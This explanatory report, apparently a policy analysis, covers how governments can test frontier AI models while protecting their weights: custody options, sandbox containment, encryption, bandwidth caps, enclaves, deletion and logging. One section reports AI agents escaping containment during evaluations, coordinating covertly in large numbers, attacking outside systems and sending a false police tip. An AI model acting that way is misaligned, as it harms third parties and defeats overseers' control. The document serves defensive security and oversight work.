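| Developer's interface | Developer | Developer's administrators | Evaluators and developer | Restricted accounts and a test interface | Classified questions; no proof of which model is answering |
| Developer's premises | Developer | Developer's administrators; a visitor if controls fail | Evaluators and usually developer | A secure room with no way to take files out | Staffing; dependence on the company |
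| Government facility | Government, with the original still at the developer | Administrators on both sides | Government | An accredited data center with staff to run it | A second place to steal from; the developer can't see or stop misuse |
| Sealed environment | The machine, in encrypted form | Nobody, if the design holds | Evaluators only, if the design holds | Special hardware and a program that both sides accept | Interactive tests; hardware flaws; leaks through the results |

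If the questions aren't classified, testing through the developer's interface seems the sensible default, because it adds the least new risk to the weights. The case for government custody is strongest for the small set of tests whose questions would be dangerous in a company's hands. A government could ask for a copy of the weights for those tests alone and wipe the machine afterwards.

### What CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI are known to use

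CAISI has published the most, but its usual arrangement is unclear. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". The official wording is only that the agreements "support" such testing, so CAISI could do much of its work over an ordinary interface. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists. CAISI hasn't said whether one of these agencies hosts the classified tests, or who holds the weights.

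The NSA has disclosed less, and nothing on the public record shows whether it has received any developer's weights. The executive order doesn't specify where the tests take place. The agency's classified networks and long experience of guarding secrets would make it an obvious host for a government copy, but that is an inference from what it does generally.

UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. That figure doesn't separate tests over an interface from tests on the institute's own machines. No public account shows the institute holding the weights of an unreleased closed model. Interface access is the most likely arrangement for most of its work because it is much easier to set up, though the institute hasn't confirmed that in any detail.

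### The host must also contain the model

When the model acts as an agent, a test involves two sets of computers. One runs the model and has the weights in memory. The other runs the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs commands and uses tools. Different organizations may run the two sets. For example, an evaluator with only an interface account to the model might still run the sandbox, and would then have to keep the agent inside it.

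Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The Mitiga co-founder who wrote the article counts more than 80, but he sells security services and doesn't list the cases, so the companies' disclosures are the safer figure. About half of the incidents affected outside parties. The affected systems included those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an Australian government health portal, and web forms of the US State Department.

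The Hugging Face case had the most thorough outside investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A host that plans only for a single misbehaving agent would be badly prepared for hundreds acting together.

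Anthropic's incidents are closer to what could happen in a government test. The company mostly blamed operational failures. The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Neither organization made sure the machines were disconnected. A developer and an agency could easily make the same mistake, especially if one supplies the model and the other the sandbox.

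Some of the incidents also took a long time to come to light or to reach the people affected:

- Anthropic said that a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there.
- Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

All of these are longer than the 30-day US review period. If a model escaped during a review and nobody noticed for that long, the agency might already have closed the accounts, wiped the machines and moved its staff to the next model.

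These developers' reports show that a well-resourced company can fail to contain a model, but they cover the developers' own training and evaluations, so they can't establish how often models have escaped from government tests. A smaller government office has no obvious reason to expect better results unless it gives the agent access to far less.

### What NIST, the NSA and CISA advised in October 2026

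On October 16, 2026, the three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its ten voluntary practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, a description that fits government evaluators about as well as companies.

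The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits that its operator has set. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. Here, as the National Law Review explains, the AI system is the source. The advice on prevention is fairly concrete:

- **Least privilege.** Give the agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. An agent that is supposed to find flaws in one practice server has no need for the password to another.
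- **Single-use infrastructure.** Where possible, build fresh machines for a task and discard them afterwards, so that anything the agent has left behind disappears with them.
- **A network allowlist.** Block every connection except those on a short approved list, and send the approved ones through a monitored gateway.
- **Attention to the weights.** Watch particularly for ways in which an agent could copy model weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it.

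The agent being tested could itself steal the weights, so containing it is part of keeping them secure. The simplest protection is to keep the weights on a machine that the sandbox can't reach except by exchanging text with the model. This separation is almost automatic when evaluators run the sandbox at their own site and use the model through the developer's interface. A government facility that runs the model and the sandbox in the same room has to build the separation itself, even if the room is disconnected from the internet, because people still carry results out.

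The agencies also tell operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Humans and AI systems should both attack the controls before the operator relies on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, AI systems should do this only where an action outside the intended scope couldn't harm critical systems. A test should start only once senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

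To detect an escape, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machines and the network, and prevent the agent from accessing the monitors or their logs. They can also plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. After an incident, they should shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and restart only after verifying that containment works. Responding to a serious incident in the third week of a 30-day review could take most of the remaining time.

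The agencies advise operators to preserve the weights, intermediate versions of the model and the test environment for as long as an investigation needs them, which conflicts with the usual rule that a tester deletes everything at the end. After an escape, the government could therefore hold a model for longer when the developer had most reason to worry about its security. The developer and the agency holding the model could address this by agreeing in advance that the agency will return or seal the evidence, or that the developer will keep the weights and the agency will keep only the sandbox.

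According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop called the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. However, a TechRadar article points out that the listed monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. The article also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an outsider plants hidden instructions for the agent. If an attacker used such instructions to make a model send out its weights, the theft would count as a cybersecurity incident under the older rules but not as a control incident.

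NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response publication to AI and to examine how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, and they asked for a clear division of responsibilities among the organizations involved. For a government test, that would mean naming beforehand who checks that the sandbox is offline, who can stop the model without asking permission, and who calls the owner of any outside system the model reaches.

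## How the weights are kept from being copied

If a government runs its own copy of a model, the developer sends the copy, the agency stores it, a server runs it, and someone later deletes it. Encryption protects the weights well during transfer and storage. They are harder to protect while the model runs, because a processor can only calculate with readable numbers, so anyone who can read the server's memory during that time can copy the weights. A model that never leaves the developer's servers needs the same protection during storage and use.

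### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. The usual scale has five security levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organization, which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to armed break-ins, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and based the levels on those estimates.

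| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The basic security that almost any technology company has |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who aren't making this target a priority | Disk encryption; weights only on a few monitored systems; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated storage devices; software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard |
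| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outbound data; confidential computing; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND's claims are more cautious for the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

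RAND wrote its advice for AI companies, but much of it applies to a government that takes a copy of the weights. One of the 38 attack methods RAND lists is to find a less secure copy of the same data, and a careless agency's copy could be one. But RAND also assumes that a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A test copy has no customers, so an agency could cut it off from outside networks far more completely.

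An agency's secrecy rules don't guarantee that the weights are safe. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies. Formal accreditation covers only part of the problem. Compliance with FedRAMP High, a strict federal standard for cloud services, is one of about 40 measures RAND lists for SL4.

### What developers and standards bodies ask for

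Some developers use RAND's scale, or something close to it, in their own rules. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic began running its most capable model under a standard called ASL-3, which is designed mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard included early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

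The EU's July 2025 code of practice requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. Its measures for unreleased weights include encryption during transfer and storage.

These rules apply to developers, and no equivalent exists for the people who test the models. After a May 2026 event with about 40 experts, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* noted that there was still no shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards for outside evaluators.

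Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. If these guesses are right, the developers can resist criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, the attacker a government should worry about most when a model is good at hacking.

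The same commentary describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group gained access to the model rather than custody of its weights, but evaluators hold the same kind of access as the contractor did.

According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn SL5, RAND's top security level, into a standard that companies could adopt. The UK government was still gathering basic information in January 2026, when it asked industry and researchers about current capabilities and practical constraints in *Secure AI infrastructure*. Its intended respondents included specialists in confidential computing and suppliers of equipment that controls the movement of data between networks of different sensitivity. On October 1, UK AISI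 reported recent security changes to its own frontier evaluations and described the work that remained.

### Transfer and storage

The developer first encrypts the weight files with a randomly chosen key, typically 256 bits long. The files are useless without the key, so the drive or network link that carries them doesn't need extraordinary protection, and the receiving agency can store them on fairly ordinary disks. The key, which is tiny by comparison, needs most of the protection.

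Large organizations usually encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key. This method, called envelope encryption, lets them keep the second key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and never releases them. To decrypt the weights, a server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which checks the server's authorization and returns the decrypted data key.

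The location of that device decides who can open the files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and a developer, compares three places for the system that manages the keys:

- **The developer's account at the cloud company that runs the model.** This is the easiest to set up, but a thief who takes over the administrator's account can find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt them.
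- **A separate machine that the developer owns.** A hijacked cloud account no longer suffices. The developer now has to build a secure key server and protect its connection to the outside network.
- **Inside the same sealed hardware that runs the model.** The key never leaves that hardware. The paper reads RAND as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5, though the engineering is difficult because sealed hardware often has no permanent storage of its own.

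In a government test, the second choice would also let the developer approve or refuse each start of the model, because the agency could hold the encrypted weights while the developer kept the key server. If the developer refused, the agency could finish a session already running but couldn't begin another. A developer that gives up its copy entirely has no such control. But the agency may not want a company to be able to stop a classified test halfway through.

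The developer and the agency can also split the key between them. In the simplest version, the developer generates a random number as long as the key and keeps it as its share. It then compares the number with the key bit by bit, writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match, and gives the result to the agency. Either share alone is a string of random bits that reveals nothing about the key. Comparing the two shares in the same way restores the key. Other schemes let any three of five people restore a key, which helps if one of them is ill or loses a share.

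Splitting the key protects it only until somebody combines the shares. If that happens on an ordinary server, its administrator can copy the complete key from memory. The shares should therefore be combined only inside a security module or a sealed part of a processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions research into a related arrangement where outside parties would validate the software and run independent key servers.

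For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when somebody needs to load the model. This suits a government test, where evaluators might load the weights on Monday morning and run tests until Friday. Attackers could not reach the key server once the weights were loaded and it was disconnected again.

### Isolated networks and limits on outbound data

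Once the weights are readable in a server's memory, the next protection is to block every way a thief could send them out. RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) requires weights to stay on a completely isolated network unless they are serving customers, and it restricts data transfer so tightly that even an authorized person couldn't take large amounts of data out of the room. Phones, drives and unfamiliar cables also have to stay out of the room. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

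Complete isolation is awkward if evaluators work elsewhere, because they have to send prompts in and get answers out. The alternative is a slow connection. Model weights are enormous and text is small, so a link can be fast enough for testing and still far too slow for a theft. The time to copy a model is:

time = size ÷ rate

At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 terabytes of weights come to 8.4 trillion bits.

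| Outbound limit | Time to copy 8.4 trillion bits |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.7 days |
| 3.2 megabits per second | 30 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 97 days |

A cap of about 3.2 megabits per second would therefore be just low enough to prevent a full copy during a 30-day US review, even if the thief used the whole connection continuously and nobody noticed. A thief caught after one day would have copied about 35 gigabytes, or 3 percent of the file.

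The same cap would hardly affect ordinary testing, because 3.2 megabits per second carries more than 65,000 English words per second at six bytes per word. It would affect some deeper tests, such as those that record the probability of every possible next fragment of text. If a model chooses among 100,000 fragments and each probability takes two bytes, each step produces 200 kilobytes, and the connection could carry only two steps per second. The evaluator would have to analyze the probabilities inside the facility and take out a summary.

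The calculation is optimistic in several ways:

- **Compression.** A thief can round the numbers to half a byte each. The copy is then somewhat worse but half the size, and the cap would have to fall to 1.6 megabits per second.
- **Several channels.** If five servers have the weights and each may send 3.2 megabits per second, a thief who controls all five needs six days. The limit has to cover the facility's total traffic, including backups and maintenance connections.
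- **Physical removal.** No network limit affects a person who leaves with a drive.
- **Time outside the review.** The thief's clock starts when the weights arrive and stops only when the agency deletes them, which may take longer than 30 days.

An intruder who takes over the server can change a software cap on outgoing data, so RAND calls for limits enforced in hardware at Security Level 4 (SL4). A separate device on the only cable out of the room would enforce the cap in this way.

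RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it. Many of a company's objections don't apply to a short government test with a few dozen users and no paying customers, so the case for a strict limit seems much stronger there.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Isolation and outbound limits don't stop the server's own administrators from copying the weights, but confidential computing is meant to. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, so that even the operating system can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, called an attestation. Without it, a developer couldn't tell a genuine enclave from an ordinary server.

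The following sequence combines the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the account by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*:

1. Engineers write a small program to load the weights and run the model. Both sides read its source code. Each side then converts the code into a runnable program and checks that the two results are identical, so neither can substitute a different version.
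2. The server starts the enclave. The processor creates a new memory key. As each layer of software loads, the layer below computes a digital fingerprint of it.
3. The processor puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The report also contains a temporary public key. Anyone can use this to encrypt a message, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
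4. The developer's key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the agreed software. It also looks for a random number that it has just supplied, because an attacker might otherwise reuse an old report.
5. If all of this is right, the key server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors, which do the actual calculation.
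7. When the test is over, the server shuts the enclave down and the processor destroys the memory key.

The graphics processors need their own protection because weights and prompts also pass through their memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor with this protection. Engineers can connect a graphics processor that lacks it to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two processors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this method isn't completely secure.

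Anthropic described its own version in June 2025 as early research. A small trusted loader would decrypt the weights and accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed. The rest of the system, which changes more often, would never have access to the unencrypted weights. Some of the available processors could not share encrypted memory with the main server, so Anthropic expected to keep relying on its computing suppliers for physical security and for some of the software that separates one customer's machines from another's.

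RAND's experts were nearly unanimous in 2024 that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it wasn't yet ready for production. It has since become easier to buy, and Cohere sells a service that runs its models this way.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explains that the hardware protection should stop the machine's administrator from reading the weights or keys. It doesn't protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, a dishonest administrator of the key server, or information leaks through timing and similar side effects. The machine's owner can still switch it off. Flaws in the program may be the most likely of these problems in a government test. A bug in the developer's serving software could let a malicious prompt extract data that the hardware would otherwise protect.

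### Two pilots with AI evaluations

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately harmless rehearsal. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data, the two organizations approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and sent back the results.

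The whole pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, even though the test involved only five questions and a model that anyone could download. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot protected no real secrets.

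The second pilot did. In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. Two groups took part:

- AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
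- Singapore's AI safety institute, which is a government evaluator, used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Neither group could see the weights, and the design hid their prompts from Google DeepMind. This is the best evidence so far that a government tester and a large developer can both keep their secrets in one test, but the conditions were easy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that was already on sale, and its weights fit on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large 4 would need at least 14 of those processors for its weights alone, and every connection between them would have to be protected.

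The 2026 paper describes other gaps. Both sides were supposed to be able to inspect the code or, for secret parts, confirm that they used only approved elementary operations that couldn't send data out. Google's code relied on too many proprietary components for this, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google had checked. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to compare fingerprints, because the build process uses private signing keys.

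The evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google, which developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. The test would be stronger if a third party owned the machines and each side verified the report itself.

People disagree about how close this is to routine use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it would suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues, using a figure from Nvidia, put the loss of computing speed below 5 percent and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle. Both may be right, because the low figure applies to the processors themselves and nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a cluster large enough for a leading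 model.

The 2026 paper also speculates that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model. If the model tampered with its own weights or sandbox, the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require additional monitoring, because the system described in the paper takes fingerprints only when the software loads, so they wouldn't reflect later changes in memory.

### When someone can reach the machine

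In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the confidential-computing protections of several widely used processors. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. Nvidia's documentation also excludes physical attacks.

An enclave's vulnerability to physical attack may be tolerable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider, since a thief would have to get into a guarded data center. In a government test, the organization hosting the enclave may be the one the other side wants to keep out. An agency that hosts it has full physical access to a machine containing the developer's weights. If the developer is the host, the agency's secret questions are exposed in the same way.

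Keeping the servers in a neutral building would help, as would locks, cameras and seals that both the developer and the agency check. Confidential computing is worthwhile at an agency's own site because it protects against remote intruders and administrators who never enter the server room. However, it doesn't prove that the agency itself can't get at the weights.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

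All these protections depend on encryption and digital signatures, and AI models have started to find new results in the underlying mathematics. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many older methods if anyone builds a large enough one.

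Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The statement confirmed that findings by US companies affect some cryptography now in use, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that it didn't identify the affected systems. In a separate advisory that day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods.

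The statement doesn't imply that anyone can now open an encrypted drive of model weights. Anthropic's finding concerns ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Developers would normally encrypt the weights with a different kind of cipher, such as AES-256, which no known quantum method comes close to breaking. Experts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* considered the attack far from practical even against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and one said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards as adopted.

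The transfer is more exposed than the stored files. A spy could record the encrypted weights as they cross a network, along with the exchange that set up the key, and wait for a way to break that exchange. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. A stolen model loses commercial value quickly as better ones appear, so it would lose most of that value in ten years but might not in one. The developer can avoid the problem by sending the weights on an encrypted drive and the key by a separate courier, so that neither crosses a network.

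Attestation depends on the chip's signature. An attacker who could forge that signature could make an ordinary server look like a genuine enclave, and the key server would release the key to it. The forgery would have to happen while the key server was still in use, so old recordings wouldn't help. Replacing a weak signature method in hardware is slow. The NSA warned that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

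Products bought for US national security systems from January 1, 2027 must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An agency buying servers to hold models should therefore check how the chips sign their reports as well as how the disks encrypt data.

### Deletion and proof of deletion

At the end of a test, the agency has to find every copy. Besides the files the developer sent, there may be backups, temporary files, memory dumps from crashed programs, and versions that evaluators trained further. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole scheme, and that an unencrypted copy left over from preparing the model is easier to steal than the protected one.

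The quickest way to erase the weights is to destroy the encryption keys first. If the disks only ever held encrypted weights, this immediately makes everything on them unreadable, including fragments that a normal deletion would miss. Solid-state drives can keep such fragments because they move data around internally, leaving old pieces in areas that ordinary software can't overwrite. The agency must also destroy every backup of the keys. RAND's SL5 rules out alternative ways to recover keys, which makes this simpler but means that an accident could cut off access to the weights too early. That hardly matters for a test copy, because the developer still has the original.

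The agency then wipes the disks, in case somebody copied a key earlier or an unencrypted file reached a disk by mistake. NIST's guidance on media sanitization distinguishes clearing a disk with ordinary commands, purging it so that even laboratory techniques can't recover the data, and physically destroying it. Destroying the keys counts as purging under certain conditions, including that no sensitive data reached the disk before encryption was on. Shredding a few drives costs very little compared with weights worth billions of dollars to a rival.

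Verifying any of this is much harder for the developer. Neither a signed certificate nor an employee watching the shredder can rule out another copy. An enclave gives better evidence. In the 2024 pilot, both sides approved the software, the hardware attested it, and it removed the remaining data as the enclave shut down. If the key was available only to that enclave, and the approved software couldn't write the weights out unencrypted, the developer has good reason to believe that no readable copy survived, though it still has to trust the chip and everyone with physical access to it.

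Encryption keys also let the agency preserve evidence for investigators after an escape, as the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends. The agency can keep the encrypted disks and destroy its own share of the key, leaving the developer with the other share and a sealed backup of the agency's. Investigators can then decrypt the disks with the developer's cooperation, but anyone who steals them from the agency cannot read them.

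## How access is logged and the logs are kept trustworthy

If an agency runs its own copy of a model, the developer can't see what happens to the weights, and a log is the best evidence it can get. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft for organizations of any kind, defines a log as a record of events within an organization's computing assets. In a model test, the log should show who did what to the model or its weights, when, from where and by whose authority. Axios reported no details of the logs that the US framework requires, so the general federal rules on logging are the closest guide.

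### Three logs and what goes in them

A single log of everything would be hard to use, because some events happen a few times a day and others thousands of times, and only some of them are secret. It makes sense to keep three:

- The weight log records each time a program reads, copies or deletes a file of weights. If the staff load the model once a day, nearly every entry comes from the same program at about the same hour.
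- The administrative log records changes to permissions, encryption keys, software, network settings and the logging itself. It might grow by a few dozen entries a day.
- The query log records what evaluators and their software send to the model and what comes back. Tests of agents could add tens of thousands of entries a day.

US agencies take their security measures from NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). Under it, each log entry should establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or things involved. A joint test also needs a record of who approved the action, which isn't on this list.

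The entries below are invented. They assume a model whose weights fill 210 files of 5 gigabytes each, or 1.05 terabytes in all.

| Field | Weight log | Administrative log | Query log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | Nov 9, 09:02:17 | Nov 9, 23:41:05 | Nov 10, 10:15:33 |
| Person | M. Okafor, operator | M. Okafor, operator | R. Haddad, evaluator |
| Account | loader-1 | admin-3 | eval-7 |
| Source | Server A | Administrator's workstation 2 | Test room, desk 4 |
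| Action | Read a file | Let eval-7 read the weight files | Sent a prompt |
| Object | Weight file 41 of 210 | Weight folder | Reduced-safeguard version, build 3 |
| Amount | 5 gigabytes | 1 permission | 900 words in, 3,200 out; 14 tool calls, 1 refused |
| Approved by | J. Lind, request 118 | (blank) | Test plan, item 12 |
| Outcome | Success | Success | Success |

The administrative entry is the worrying one because someone made the change shortly before midnight, without an approval, and an evaluator has no obvious reason to read weight files. It could still be an honest repair that nobody wrote up. The weight log would show whether eval-7 ever used the permission, and the door records would show whether Okafor was in the building. If Okafor was not there, someone else probably had the operator's password. NIST lists comparing logs with physical access records among its optional measures.

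Theft is hard to spot in the weight log because copying a file involves reading it and writing the contents somewhere else. A theft can therefore begin with the same 210 reads as a normal start of the model. Counting the reads can help detect the theft. If the staff started the model 12 times during the review, the log should contain 12 × 210 = 2,520 reads. If it contains 2,730, somebody read the complete set once more than the test required. But once the weights are in the server's memory, a thief can copy them from there without touching the files. Only the administrative log might then show signs of the theft, such as the use of a debugging tool that nobody had requested.

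The query log has to include the model's replies as well as the prompts, because investigators can't count on reproducing an incident by sending the same prompt again. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. For agents, the log should also include actions that the controls rejected, since a rejected attempt to open the weight folder may be the only early warning. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 advise operators to keep enough to reconstruct each agent's tool calls and reasoning, including rejected actions, according to the National Law Review.

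Agents also need separate identities. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving each one its own short-lived credential. If several hundred agents share an evaluator's account, as could easily happen in a cyber test, the log records all their actions under that one account, and no one can tell from it which agent did what.

### What federal rules require

Federal law makes NIST's catalogue binding on civilian agencies. The fifth revision, from 2020, is still in force. NIST issued a minor update, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025. Its only changes to the logging chapter were to some cross-references. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* still listed 5.2.0 as the latest release a year later.

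The catalogue leaves many blanks for agencies to fill in. An agency decides which events to log, how often somebody reviews the entries and how long to keep them. The catalogue also offers a menu of stronger protections for the log, and several would suit a model test:

- keep the log on a physically separate machine, so that an intruder on the model's server can't reach it;
- write it to media that nobody can overwrite;
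- add cryptographic signatures that reveal changes;
- require two people to approve before anyone moves or deletes entries;
- shut the system down if logging fails.

The last of these is drastic for a hospital or a tax office, but an agency can interrupt a model test, and an intruder may try to disable the log first.

Agencies rate each system by the harm a breach would do, and the rating determines the minimum set of security controls. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH AU-9(3)*, a third-party catalogue, lists cryptographic protection of logs as a requirement only for high-impact systems. A server holding an unreleased frontier model ought to be rated high-impact, but the agency decides the rating itself.

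Some agencies go further. The Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) includes two-person approval, read-only access to logs, and the NIST measure on coordinating logs with outside organizations. The coordination measure is more relevant to a government test of a company's model than almost anything else in the chapter.

The other main rule, memorandum M-21-31, has changed recently. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2021, after investigators of the SolarWinds hack and other intrusions had found that several agencies lacked the logs they needed. OMB gave agencies two years to reach the top level of the memorandum's logging scale. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies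 had missed the deadline.

OMB's director rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, with a new memorandum, M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, argued that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor affordable for most agencies. M-21-31 had required 12 months of active storage and another 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. M-26-14 requires agencies to keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

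The new memorandum also requires that the logs make it possible to determine, among other things, the identity behind each operation, which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed, any change to privileges, and how much data an incident affected. Clocks must follow a common time source so that entries from different logs can be put in order.

CISA published detailed guidance in August, which Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, describes. Agencies had to submit their logging plans by November 18, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The memorandum counts its other deadlines from the same publication date, August 20, which gives this schedule for protecting the logs themselves:

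| Level | Due | What the agency must do with its logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 18, 2026 | Store them |
| 2 | February 16, 2027 | Encrypt them in storage |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | Encrypt them in transit too, and hash them regularly |
| 4 | No date | Grant access only when someone needs it, review permissions, and get two approvals before retiring logs |

Regular hashing is the step that exposes later changes to a log, and agencies have until next summer to start. (The retention rules don't quite match. Six months of searchable logs is the stated minimum, yet an agency can reach Level 3 with three.)

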